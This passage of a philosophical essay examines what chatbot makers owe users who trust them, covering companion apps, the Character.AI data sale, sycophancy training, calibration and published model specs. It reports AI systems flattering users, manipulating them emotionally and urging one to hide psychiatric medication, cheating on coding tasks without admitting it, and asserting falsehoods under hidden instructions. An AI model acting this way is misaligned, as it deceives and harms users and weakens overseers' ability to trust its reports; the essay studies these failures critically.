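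Function-based accounts come closest to supporting the argument. For Simion and Kelp, a machine that always met its obligations would lack nothing needed for trustworthiness. But the companion built to prolong conversations could also fulfil its function in every circumstance. The argument therefore works only if we judge conduct by the right standard, such as what a good adviser would do, and we can't identify that standard from perfect consistency.

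Nobody can know that a chatbot would behave well in every relevant circumstance. Ruth has only its behaviour so far. Even if conduct is all she cares about, she needs some idea of why it behaved that way to judge what it will do next. Suppose two chatbots have always encouraged her to hear Anna's side, one because its makers deliberately trained it to consider people who aren't in the conversation, and the other because this year's raters happened to like balanced answers. If next year's raters prefer agreement, the second chatbot may start taking Ruth's side after an update, and she couldn't have predicted the change from its record.

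## What do the makers of a chatbot owe the people who trust it?

If an update makes Ruth's chatbot start taking her side, people at a company made that change or failed to notice it. Ruth has never met them and wasn't thinking about them when she typed out her quarrel with Anna, but she depends on them whenever she depends on the chatbot.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 2024 report by Iason Gabriel and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, distinguishes trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. It also distinguishes trust that the assistant can do what it is supposed to do (competence trust) from trust that it acts in line with the user's interests and values (alignment trust). Ruth might trust the chatbot to know about drug interactions but doubt that it would tell her if she had been unfair to Anna. She can draw a similar distinction about the developer, which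 might mean well but be bad at spotting flattery before a release, or might be skilled but use that skill to keep her typing rather than to serve her interests.

In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o made ChatGPT praise people uncritically and validate harmful ideas. OpenAI admitted that the model had become "too sycophantic" and withdrew the update within days. If the company didn't intend the flattery, its own lapse in competence had made the assistant misaligned.

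Ryan worried that talk of trusting machines relieves their makers of responsibility. Naming the developer as a second trustee helps prevent that, but it also makes Ruth's trust harder to justify. She may notice the chatbot's mistakes, but unlike an outside assessor, she can't examine how the company decides what to reward.

### Who can change the relationship?

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the debate about companion apps has focused too much on what the AI lacks and too little on who controls it. A friendship normally meets three conditions: each friend's contributions come from that friend, no outsider can decide how one friend will treat the other, and no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship carries on as before.

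A companion app fails all three. The company that runs it decides the companion's character, can rewrite it without the companion resisting, and can switch the companion off. Parents have some of this power over a nanny, since they set her hours and duties and can dismiss her, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else. When a doctor retires, her patients begin a new relationship with another doctor, whereas a company that replaces a companion's model gives the new one the same name and saved conversations and expects the user to continue the same relationship.

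Lange compares the arrangement to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under Roxane's balcony and feeds Christian the words to woo her. If Roxane disliked something Christian said and complained to him, her complaint would not reach the man who chose the words. Lange thinks this would be true even if she knew Cyrano was feeding Christian his lines.

Suppose Ruth tells a friend that she has been depressed. The friend sees how upset Ruth is, has probably confided in her too, and will have to face her after repeating it to anyone. If Ruth tells a companion app instead, the provider decides what happens to the information. The provider has confided nothing in her, and she can't confront it in the conversation where she made herself vulnerable. Lange calls this displaced vulnerability. For the same reason, nobody in the conversation has made a commitment when the companion says it cares,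 or can apologise when an update makes its replies cold.

Lange argues that this is wrong, first by comparing the company to a financial firm that gives its advisers scripts for winning clients' confidence. A client tells her adviser about her fears and her family, and comes to rely on him. The firm can't then say that it promised nothing and that she chose to trust him, because it designed the service to make her rely on it. A company that gives a companion a warm persona and a memory to make users rely on it also takes on obligations. Lange then argues that even a firm that gave notice of changes and treated clients fairly would do wrong if it kept encouraging them to expect a personal relationship it couldn't guarantee. Lange allows that other considerations, such as the good the service does, could outweigh this wrong.

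The first step is convincing, but the second is less so. Schools encourage children to rely on teachers who may leave at the end of the year, and we don't usually object if the school handles the departure well. Lange could answer that the departing teacher can say goodbye, and that her replacement doesn't use her name. That is a real difference, but a provider could remove much of it by announcing changes and giving a new model a new name. Companies would then be at fault more for how they use their power than for having it.

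Lange draws three duties from the argument. First, providers should not let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless they are willing to keep that promise. This is close to Hawley's view that trustworthy people avoid commitments they can't keep. Second, providers should separate decisions about updates from their commercial interests, for instance by submitting to independent review and limiting how they make money from intimate disclosures. Third, if they can't guarantee continuity, they should either not suggest it or help people through the change with advance notice, an opt-out period, and a copy of their conversations.

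Ruth's chatbot is not a companion app, but Lange applies a weaker version of the argument to general-purpose systems. Their makers know that users confide in these systems, so they must either steer users away from doing so or accept some of the obligations that come with it. The argument does not apply to a companion that someone runs on her own computer and fully controls, because no outsider can revise it.

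### The chatbot as a salesperson

Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, propose thinking of chatbots as highly skilled salespeople whose goals come from the organisation that deploys them. They argue that people trust chatbots because the language is fluent, the replies seem attentive and consistent, and the product is easy to use. Users can't tell from any of this whose interests the chatbot serves. Good salespeople also lower customers' resistance by making them feel understood, but unlike chatbots, they are morally accountable for what they do.

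This gives Ruth good reason to ask who deployed any chatbot she uses and what they gain if she follows its suggestions. But it seems too pessimistic as a general description. Gulati and Oliver think that the deploying organisation's goals rarely match users' well-being, but they don't estimate how often the two match. A hospital may deploy a chatbot because it wants patients to take the right dose. A company that sells an office assistant loses customers if the assistant writes bad emails, so its interests largely match Ruth's when she uses it for email. Their interests may diverge when she asks about Anna, because Ruth might renew her subscription after getting advice that she liked but that harmed her.

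Gulati and Oliver also suggest that meeting the European guidelines for trustworthy AI could make people trust chatbots less. A company that explained its error rates and its use of personal data might put users off. But if people would stop trusting a chatbot once they knew these things, their trust fails Baier's test, because it doesn't survive the discovery of what it rests on. Makers therefore owe users the information even if sharing it reduces trust.

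### Obligations to a community

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) start from Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are persons through their relationships with others. They object to treating trust as something a company can engineer into a product and then certify. In their view, trust in AI is a moral relationship between people, with the system in the middle, and it grows through long collaboration with the communities the system affects. They add that people who have experienced surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust even a system that meets every formal standard, so makers shouldn't treat distrust as a fault to correct.

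One argument about what makers owe users draws on Cornelius Ewuoso's work on medical AI. When nobody can follow how a program reaches its conclusions, doctor and patient can't exchange the information they need, it is unclear who is responsible, and the patient can't make an informed decision. Explaining the program helps, but it isn't enough if the decision also depends on the patient's religion or role in the family and nobody asked about those. Makers should therefore involve communities in the design and record whom they consulted and how they used what they heard.

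On this account, the makers of Ruth's chatbot plausibly owe something to Anna too. Its advice affected her as much as it affected Ruth, and its saved notes may describe her faults, although she never agreed to that.

The account is easiest to apply to an organization such as a clinic, which can work with the same community for years. A general-purpose chatbot has users all over the world, and it is unclear which communities its makers should consult. Communities can also treat their own members unfairly. Ruth's relatives, for example, might think that daughters should do all the caring. Amugongo and colleagues answer that African communitarianism combines solidarity with respect for each person's dignity. Makers would still have to decide what dignity requires when the family disagrees.

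They also describe trustworthiness as a relation that people experience, rather than a property a system gains by meeting standards. This seems to confuse trustworthiness with trust. A community might trust its clinic's chatbot completely after years of consultation, and still be wrong to trust it because the chatbot leaks their records.

### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI's bankruptcy in 2026 raised the question of what happens to users' confidences when the company holding them runs out of money. Users of the service created characters for others to talk to, and some treated the characters as therapists, friends or romantic partners. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in 2025. In early 2026 it settled several lawsuits that accused it of pushing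 teenagers towards self-harm and suicide. It filed for bankruptcy that October and looked for a buyer.

Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the assets for sale included private conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. They also included location-related data and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it had flagged. Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company that had existed for one day. The proposed agreement did not restrict how the buyer could use the conversations or whom it could pass them to.

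Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge let the bid stand only if the company named the backer, which turned out to be the investment firm Octave Advisors, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. California's attorney general said that Character.AI had promised users not to sell their data, and that bankruptcy didn't release the company from consumer protection law. The coalition asked the court to reject the terms, or at least to exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) relays a statement by North Carolina's attorney general that the court ordered an independent ombudsman to review how any sale would affect privacy.

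Character.AI announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won its auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Under the announced terms, the buyer will receive adults' accounts and conversations, but not the accounts of users under 18 or the data associated with them. Character.AI says this is not a sale of data to a data buyer, because Smirks and Pangs will keep running the service and users will keep their characters and chat histories. The sale still needs the court's approval, and a hearing is scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

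The final terms met one of the attorneys general's main demands, though perhaps not completely. The attorneys general had also objected to selling conversations that users had while they were minors. A nineteen-year-old who confided in a character at sixteen now has an adult's account, and the announcement doesn't mention such cases. It says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but it describes no binding limits on what the buyer may do with adults' conversations.

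The case illustrates displaced vulnerability. A bidder, a judge and 42 attorneys general argued over what people had told their companions, and no user could have settled the matter by talking to a character. The case also shows a conflict between two of the obligations Lange thinks providers have. Transferring the conversations would give strangers what users had confided to a different company, but without them the companions would lose their memory of the people who are attached to them. Asking each adult for permission would respect both interests, although many people would probably never reply.

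A user with good reason to trust Character.AI's original owners would still have had little reason to trust whoever bought it. Makers who invite people to confide in a product therefore need to plan for its failure, perhaps by making a binding promise to delete conversations before any sale unless the user agrees to transfer them.

### When does inviting trust become deception?

A companion chatbot that tells a user it will miss her invites her trust by saying something that is probably false. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, sort such cases by what a system claims about itself. The claims build on each other, from resembling a human, to having its own goals, to having feelings and a lasting self.

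| Level | What the system claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | A robot vacuum cleaner that doesn't speak | Always, as far as this kind of deception goes |
| 1 | A human-like manner, with reminders that it is a machine | An assistant that says "I am just a robot" | For most uses |
| 2 | Goals or a point of view, without correcting the user's impression | An exercise coach that says "I believe in you!" | For a strong reason, such as better health or learning |
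| 3 | Feelings or a lasting self | A companion that says it loves and misses its user | In rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

Babel and colleagues add that users should consent at every level, through a proper discussion of the risks rather than by accepting a page of terms. They want designers to justify such deception instead of making systems human-like by default, though they don't say that all of it is wrong.

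One experiment suggests why designers might be tempted to use emotional appeals. A robot tried to influence people's estimates of how many jelly beans were in a jar. It had more success when it said that using its guess would make it happy than when it cited its computer vision system, even though its happiness was no reason to think the guess was accurate.

The levels help people compare products, but the boundaries between them are doubtful. Babel and colleagues define deception as deliberately leading someone towards a belief known to be untrue, yet they take no position on whether AI could be sentient. They would do better to object that companies let companions claim feelings without good evidence that they have any. The framework also lets a correction lower a system's level too easily. A vacuum cleaner that says "I love to vacuum!" returns to level 1 if it adds that it is a robot and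 can't really love things. That seems right for a joke, but a companion that declares its love all evening shouldn't count as transparent because of one sentence at the end.

Other designs exploit trust without making any false claim about feelings. In *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, Hiniker, Chen and colleagues define these patterns as designs that use people's impulse to build and look after relationships to get them to serve the product's interests instead of their own. They found seven kinds in interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, the ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI's characters.

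Some chatbots bait users into arguments by accusing them of not really loving the chatbot. One user explained that these arguments quickly used up the free messages, after which the user had to pay to continue. Others ask for care, with lines such as "Don't abandon me". Some create a false sense of intimacy by treating ordinary remarks as brave confessions, or prolong a conversation by ending every answer with another offer, even when the topic is how to cook potatoes. Chatbots may also praise users excessively, make them doubt their own judgement, or isolate them from other people. In one conversation, a chatbot character encouraged a user to stop taking psychiatric medication and hide the pills from her parents.

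In the example of isolation closest to Ruth's case, a chatbot told someone that ghosting a person "can be a necessary boundary" and then suggested how to word the message. Whether this was bad advice depends on the other person. Somebody leaving a violent partner might need this help. Such advice becomes exploitative if the chatbot encourages people to cut ties whatever the circumstances, because lonelier users talk to it more.

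Hiniker and colleagues give vivid examples but no rates, and participants themselves chose to share some of the excerpts, so the examples can't show how common the patterns are. They also don't show that anyone planned the patterns. The researchers accept that such behaviour could emerge by accident when companies train models to make money. A company may then not have meant to deceive anyone, but it would still be at fault if it found the pattern and kept it because it was profitable.

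### Don't users know that it is a machine?

Ruth knows that she is typing to software, as Weizenbaum's secretary did. But Hiniker and colleagues argue that people respond socially to computers even while insisting that they know these are machines. Decades of experiments have found people being polite to computers and confiding in one that had first "confided" in them. Lange adds that companies design companions so that the knowledge that they are software doesn't govern how people behave with them. A company that does this can't excuse itself by saying that hardly anyone is fooled.

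This answer is strong when companies design for that effect, but it shouldn't be applied to every user. An adult may enjoy a companion's affection as she enjoys a love song, without expecting anything from it. She has stronger grounds for complaint if she knows that the companion is a machine but not that the company earns more when she stays up late talking to it, or that the company could change its character next week. Telling people that they are talking to AI doesn't give them this information.

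Some ethicists who write about psychotherapy propose treating conversational AI as a fictional character. They try to combine the strengths of two other views, one that separates AI's real abilities from its simulated ones and one that focuses on the relationship between the person and the AI. Readers can take comfort from a character in a novel, or ask themselves what she would do, without believing that she exists. Ruth could likewise find the chatbot's sympathy soothing without concluding that anyone feels it. A clinic would then ask what the system is actually good and bad at, rather than how well it imitates a therapist.

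Comparing a chatbot's persona to a fictional character is attractive because it lets the chatbot be warm without deceiving users, and because characters have authors whom we can hold responsible. But a novel doesn't prompt readers to reveal their secrets. Lange notes that novelists also have complete control over characters readers may love, but thinks companion chatbots differ because their long two-way exchanges with users invite the expectations of a relationship. A fictional doctor's advice is meant for other characters, whereas Ruth might act on what a chatbot tells her about ibuprofen. Makers who rely on this comparison would have to present the persona as fiction clearly enough for users to treat it that way, and mark which of its statements are meant to be true.

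### When warmth helps

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue in *Situating Vulnerability* that makers would be mistaken to conclude they owe users a colder product. They cite research in which companion systems supported isolated people and, in some cases, eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. If companies remove all the warmth, some of these people will lose that help, and others will move to products with fewer safeguards.

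Xu and colleagues also argue that the harm usually comes from how a relationship develops, not from a particular phrase. "I understand, and I am here" and "That sounds difficult; here are some options" could do equal damage if the chatbot offers either without limit to someone withdrawing from everyone else.

They don't think special rules for vulnerable groups are enough either. If a 78-year-old lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse, it is unclear whether the rules for older, ill or isolated people should take priority. Someone who belongs to none of the listed groups may also become vulnerable after a divorce or the loss of a job. They propose that a system respond to the situation a conversation reveals, such as acute distress or growing dependence, and stop treating the person as vulnerable when that situation passes. They make a partial exception for minors, because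 a chatbot may be shaping a child's idea of relationships without any sign of it in the conversation.

A system that follows this advice has to infer from Ruth's words how lonely or distressed she is. Hiniker and colleagues expect companies to use the same kind of inference to identify the people most susceptible to emotional appeals. The proposal therefore works only if Ruth can trust the company's alignment as well as the chatbot's competence. Hiniker and colleagues reasonably suggest that designers should encourage attachment only to serve a specific goal of the user's, as a therapy chatbot might, and never for its own sake or mainly for profit.

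### What the law requires

Two provisions of the European Union's 2024 AI Act matter most here. Article 50 requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. Under the Act's timetable, this duty applies from August 2026. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

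Babel and colleagues think that a system claiming to have feelings may already break these rules. The requirement of significant harm makes this uncertain. A companion that tells a contented user it missed her probably doesn't meet that requirement, but one that uses the same line to keep a suicidal user from calling a friend might.

New York and California passed the first U.S. state laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer the user to crisis services. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours after that.

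California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might think it human, and to publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take measures to prevent sexually explicit material.

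Other states have followed. According to *AI Chatbots* (2026), an August survey by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, legislators in 34 states proposed around 100 chatbot bills during the year, and 16 became law, though a law may take effect months after it is signed. Most of the proposals would require regular disclosures and crisis protocols, restrict chatbots from posing as licensed medical professionals, and give minors stricter protection. Congress had not yet passed a chatbot law, although the House had approved a bill that would require disclosures, along with crisis resources and break reminders for minors.

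JCOTS reports that the state laws use vague terms such as "reasonable efforts", that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce the laws, and that long lists of exemptions might leave out mainstream providers. The provisions shared by most proposals also omit the duties that would matter most to a user whose companion changed overnight, such as notice before an update or a chance to opt out. In the Character.AI case, the attorneys general relied on both companion-chatbot laws and general privacy and consumer protection laws.

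It is also hard to say which products count as companions. JCOTS concludes that distinguishing companion chatbots from general-purpose ones makes little sense for policy, because people use both for emotional support and the risks come from features they share. California's law defines companion chatbots by whether they can meet someone's social needs and sustain a relationship, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Ruth has her chatbot write her work emails and also complains to it about Anna, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it, though a court might have to decide.

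## What can designers build in?

Laws on companion chatbots mostly cover what companies must disclose and how they must respond to a crisis. The rest of a chatbot's conduct is up to its designers, who first have to decide what to aim for.

Zanotti, who with colleagues defended the phrase "trustworthy AI", argues in *AI systems should be trustworthy, not trusted* that trust is the wrong goal, although governments and technology companies often treat low public trust in AI as a problem to solve. One reason is that trust depends on many circumstances and feelings that may have little to do with how good a system is. Another is that some common ways of winning trust, such as giving a system human-like features, are ethically questionable. Trust may also lead people to stop monitoring a system whose risks are largely unknown.

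The last reason seems the strongest, since on Nguyen's account trust partly consists in putting questions out of mind. But someone else can sometimes do the monitoring. Ruth doesn't test her father's tablets, because a regulator does. A chatbot that nobody trusts also does little good. If Ruth ignores its correct warning about ibuprofen, the warning doesn't help her father.

A better aim is appropriate reliance, in which Ruth follows the chatbot when it is right and looks elsewhere when it is wrong. This is compatible with Zanotti's view, which rules out pursuing trust for its own sake. It also fits Jones's idea of rich trustworthiness, which requires people to signal accurately what others can count on them for.

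### Saying how sure it is

The most direct signal designers can build in is a statement of how likely the chatbot's answer is to be right. These statements are calibrated if, over many answers, the stated likelihood matches the share that are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers a calibrated chatbot calls "80% sure" are correct.

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 of Ruth's questions and get 70 right. The first says "70% sure" every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but Ruth can't tell which 30 answers are wrong. The second says "90% sure" for 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and "40% sure" for the other 40, of which 16 are right. It is also perfectly calibrated, but much more useful. If Ruth accepts its 60 confident answers and looks up the other 40, she accepts 6 wrong answers, compared with 30 if she accepts every answer from the first chatbot.

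Suppose that after an update, only 45 of the second chatbot's 60 confident answers are right, and the other 40 answers are unchanged. Its confident answers are now right 75% of the time instead of 90%, a gap of 15 points. Averaged over all 100 answers, the gap is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points. Researchers often use an average like this to measure how badly calibrated a system is.

Designers can reward calibration directly. One method has the model give a probability that each answer is right, then penalises the model by the square of the difference between that probability and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model has a 70% chance of being right and gives that figure, its expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it gives 95% instead, the expected penalty rises to about 0.27. The method therefore discourages bluffing, which the usual tests reward.

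A cruder method is to withhold answers the model seems unsure of. Kalai and colleagues did this by keeping only the answers that GPT-5 gave twice, which removed 7 right answers for every 30 wrong ones. This is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about a quarter of the benefit from a right one. That is surely true for questions about drug interactions, but it may not be for pub quiz questions.

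### Is communicating reliability enough?

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, argue that designers who achieve this don't need to make AI morally trustworthy as well. Their main example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps child welfare staff in Pennsylvania decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. It gives each report a score, up to 20, for how likely child welfare services are to become involved in the case in the long run. Above a certain score, an investigation is mandatory. Below it, a staff member called a screener decides.

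The screener and the family are vulnerable because the score may be wrong, so the screener needs to know when to rely on it. Dorsch and Deroy argue that giving the tool morals would not help, because if a morally perfect person replaced the tool, the screener would still not know whether that person's score was accurate. A tool with emotions would be no better, because if it reported that it gave a score of 15 out of fear, the screener would have to work out what it was afraid of.

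The screener would learn more if the tool also reported its confidence in the score. "I am 80% confident this case scores 18 out of 20" calls for a different response from the same score at 20% confidence. The tool could also show what the score depends on, for instance that its confidence would fall to 20% if the parent had no recent drug charges. Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments in which confidence scores helped people judge when to rely on an AI system, provided the scores matched its performance.

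On one view, we need moral trust mainly when we don't know how reliable someone is. If your partner has never cut hair, you might still let them cut yours because you know they will be careful out of respect for your feelings. When developers have tested a tool against known answers, they know how reliable it is, so on this view there is little need for moral trust.

Part of the proposal mistakenly treats the F1 score as the system's confidence in a particular prediction, when it measures performance on a whole set of cases. Suppose a tool flags 100 families, 80 of them correctly, and misses 80 others it should have flagged. Its precision is 80/100 = 0.8, its recall is 80/160 = 0.5, and its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. That number is the same for every family, like the "70% sure" that the chatbot attaches to every answer. The argument requires a separate probability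 for each case. Dorsch and Deroy note that some programs, including the screening tool, already produce one.

The argument also covers only systems trained on data with known right answers, as they acknowledge. Such data could cover a question about ibuprofen, but there is no record of correct answers to whether Ruth should take some distance from her sister. If a chatbot said it was 80% sure she should, nobody could check that number. Even in the screening case, the known answer is whether the services later became involved with a family, which is not quite the same as whether a child was in danger.

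Ruth also needs either a record of the chatbot's past answers or some reason to think the company honest before she can trust the confidence score, because a company could train its chatbot to sound surer about the products it sells. Good calibration contributes a lot to trustworthiness as Ferrario understands it, since it gives people good reason to check less. It does little to satisfy accounts based on goodwill or commitment, because a company could still design a perfectly calibrated chatbot to keep Ruth up all night.

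### Training against flattery

For questions like the one about Anna, a more useful measure is to train the chatbot not to take the user's side automatically. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI called for a "firm sounding board" rather than a "sponge that doles out praise", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. Two months later, the company had its best-known failure when it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. *SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode to show how far a model can depart from its maker's specification.

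OpenAI attributed the flattery to a change in what training rewarded. The company had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and this weakened the signal that had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. But OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it and the release checks included no specific test for sycophancy.

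Designers can give users' ratings less weight, reward answers that stay correct when the user is wrong, and test for sycophancy before release. In August 2025, OpenAI reported that with GPT-5, the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke flattery fell from 14.5% to under 6% in its own test. Other measurements are less encouraging. In Naveed and Fain's test, GPT-5.4-mini, a later and smaller model, was right much more often when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, so without that instruction it was falling well short of what it could do.

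The improvement also drew complaints from many users, who found GPT-5 cold and asked for GPT-4o back. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and soon afterwards it made GPT-5 friendlier. Some of those users may have missed the flattery, but others had lost a tone they liked or a companion they had known for months. Naveed and Fain's participants likewise trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one. A company that reduces flattery may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

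Designers could also overdo it and produce a chatbot that disagrees regardless of what happened, like the critic in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A chatbot that has heard only Ruth's account would do better to ask her what Anna might say. This measure does more than any other here to meet the standard of role norms, since weighing the other person's side is part of an adviser's job.

### Getting a model to report its own faults

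Designers can also try to train models to report their own misbehavior. In late 2025 OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after each answer. The confession lists the instructions the model had to follow, states whether the model followed them, and notes any uncertainties.

The method scores the answer in the usual way and scores the confession separately, only for honesty. If the model cheats on a programming task and then admits it, the admission earns a reward and doesn't lower the score for the task. The model therefore has no incentive to hide the cheating in its confession. In tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

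Confessions don't stop the misbehaviour, and they work only for faults the model can detect. A chatbot that has cheated on a test of its code can find the evidence in its own work, but one that has flattered Ruth may find nothing to report, because the conversation doesn't show that Anna did half the driving. A company could also make the method less effective by using confessions to decide which answers to penalise, since the model might then learn to confess less.

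Even so, owning up is a large part of what we expect from trustworthy people. Hawley's account requires people to keep their commitments, and someone who can't keep one should at least say so in time for others to make different plans. An agent that told Ruth "I paid the March invoice without asking you" would give her the chance to get the money back, which would matter more to her than whether the agent felt sorry.

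OpenAI's current Model Spec, as described in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), similarly requires models to flag evidence that they are misaligned or that human oversight of them has been compromised. They must also treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly told otherwise. Claude Mythos 5 did the opposite when it treated the people it was attacking as "personas". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, finds it odd that the rule covers only side effects and suggests extending it to all of an action's effects.

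### Putting the intended character in writing

The largest AI companies now publish what they want their models to be like. Anthropic uses a constitution, which it described in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior. Anthropic gives reasons in the constitution for most of what it asks of Claude, hoping that a model that has learned the reasons will apply them well in new situations.

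Claude's constitution, as published in January 2026, sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it talks to, even with white lies. It should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It should also avoid flattery, and avoid encouraging people to depend on it when this isn't in their interest. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is. We return to such friends because they add something to our lives, not because we feel compelled to.

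OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty covers the model's knowledge, actions and uncertainty. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attention to the circumstances of everyone affected, who in Ruth's case would include Anna.

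Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the Spec that closely fits Ruth's case. The passage allows the model to point out that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and to help the user think it through. But the model should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". So a chatbot that followed the Spec might ask Ruth whether she would still want to send the message in the morning. If she said yes, it would help her write it.

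In OpenAI's chain of command, the company sets the boundaries, developers direct their products within them, and users direct the model subject to both. Users usually can't see the developer's instructions. An earlier version of these rules, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), encouraged outside developers to follow its principles about customisation and transparency but didn't require them to. Someone using a companion app built on an OpenAI model might therefore get less openness than someone using ChatGPT.

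The current Spec also has several pages on using a person's history and earlier conversations. Mowshowitz reports that the model is meant to adapt to this context without overgeneralising or revealing private information, and preferably to use it silently or naturally. This makes conversation smoother but seems to conflict with transparency. If months of complaints about Anna are shaping the chatbot's advice, telling Ruth so would help her judge it.

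Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue. He regrets that OpenAI treated passages about loving humanity and being curious as matters of style and removed them. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, but character may be a better guide when no rule applies, as in many family quarrels. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, by Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), notes that little independent guidance exists for writing such documents, and identifies eight open problems.

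### Do models follow these documents?

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured how well OpenAI's models followed the Spec in force in March 2026. They used 596 short conversations, each testing one clause. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded every reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. A reply counted as compliant if its median grade was 6 or 7.

GPT-4o complied with the Spec in 72% of the conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. Guo and Wolfe attribute some of the rise to changes in the Spec since OpenAI trained the older models, but think much of it is real. They also warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test gives trivial and important clauses the same weight. The test uses simple, everyday prompts that don't try to trick the model, so compliance could be lower under pressure.

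A bot can also comply with a developer's instructions without serving the user. In one test conversation, a developer requires a bot to always reply with a single haiku. A user writing to a partner asks for three to choose from, and the compliant answer is one. That does no harm, but the same ranking would apply if a developer had a less innocent reason for limiting what Ruth could get.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't claim full success. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the October version of its Model Spec and that it is looking for new training methods to instil it, according to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to its constitution. It also found that Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than its other recent models to assert known falsehoods when given hidden instructions to do so, which is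 hard to reconcile with a constitution that rules out white lies.

These admissions make it less clear what the companies have committed to. On Hawley's account, a published standard could give users something to hold a company to, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that people should be able to question how AI treats them. But Guo and Wolfe call the Spec a "north star", and a company can fall short of a goal like that without breaking a promise. The documents are best read as commitments to try. A user could still fairly complain if a company published such a document and then trained its models to do something else.

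### Seeming less human

Designers can also limit how human a chatbot seems by leaving out a human name and face, stopping it from claiming feelings, and having it remind users that it is a machine. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Spec calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant", a term that presented it as having a job. It is unclear whether OpenAI made this change to make the model seem less human.

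Such limits resolve Zanotti's objection to winning trust through partial deception. But the earlier experiments with human names, warning labels and supposedly human advisers suggest that the limits wouldn't change people's behaviour much.

This is not surprising, because most users, like Ruth, already know that they are talking to a machine. When she asks for a draft, it would help her more to be told something she might have overlooked, such as "I've only heard your side of this". Nobody seems to have tested whether that works better than a label, but it at least identifies the weakness in the advice.

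Reminders could also do harm. Someone who talks to a chatbot late at night because they have nobody else may not be helped by being told every three hours that it isn't a person. Removing warmth would do similar harm. Matching the tone to the conversation is more promising, and in experiments by Shi and colleagues it held up better under pressure than constant warmth. A chatbot could then be kind about Ruth's worry for her father and plain about the ibuprofen, even when both come up in the same message.

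Limits on how human a chatbot seems, such as giving it a name like bot#156, remove some false signs of trustworthiness. They don't make the chatbot more trustworthy on any of the accounts, and it can still give bad advice.

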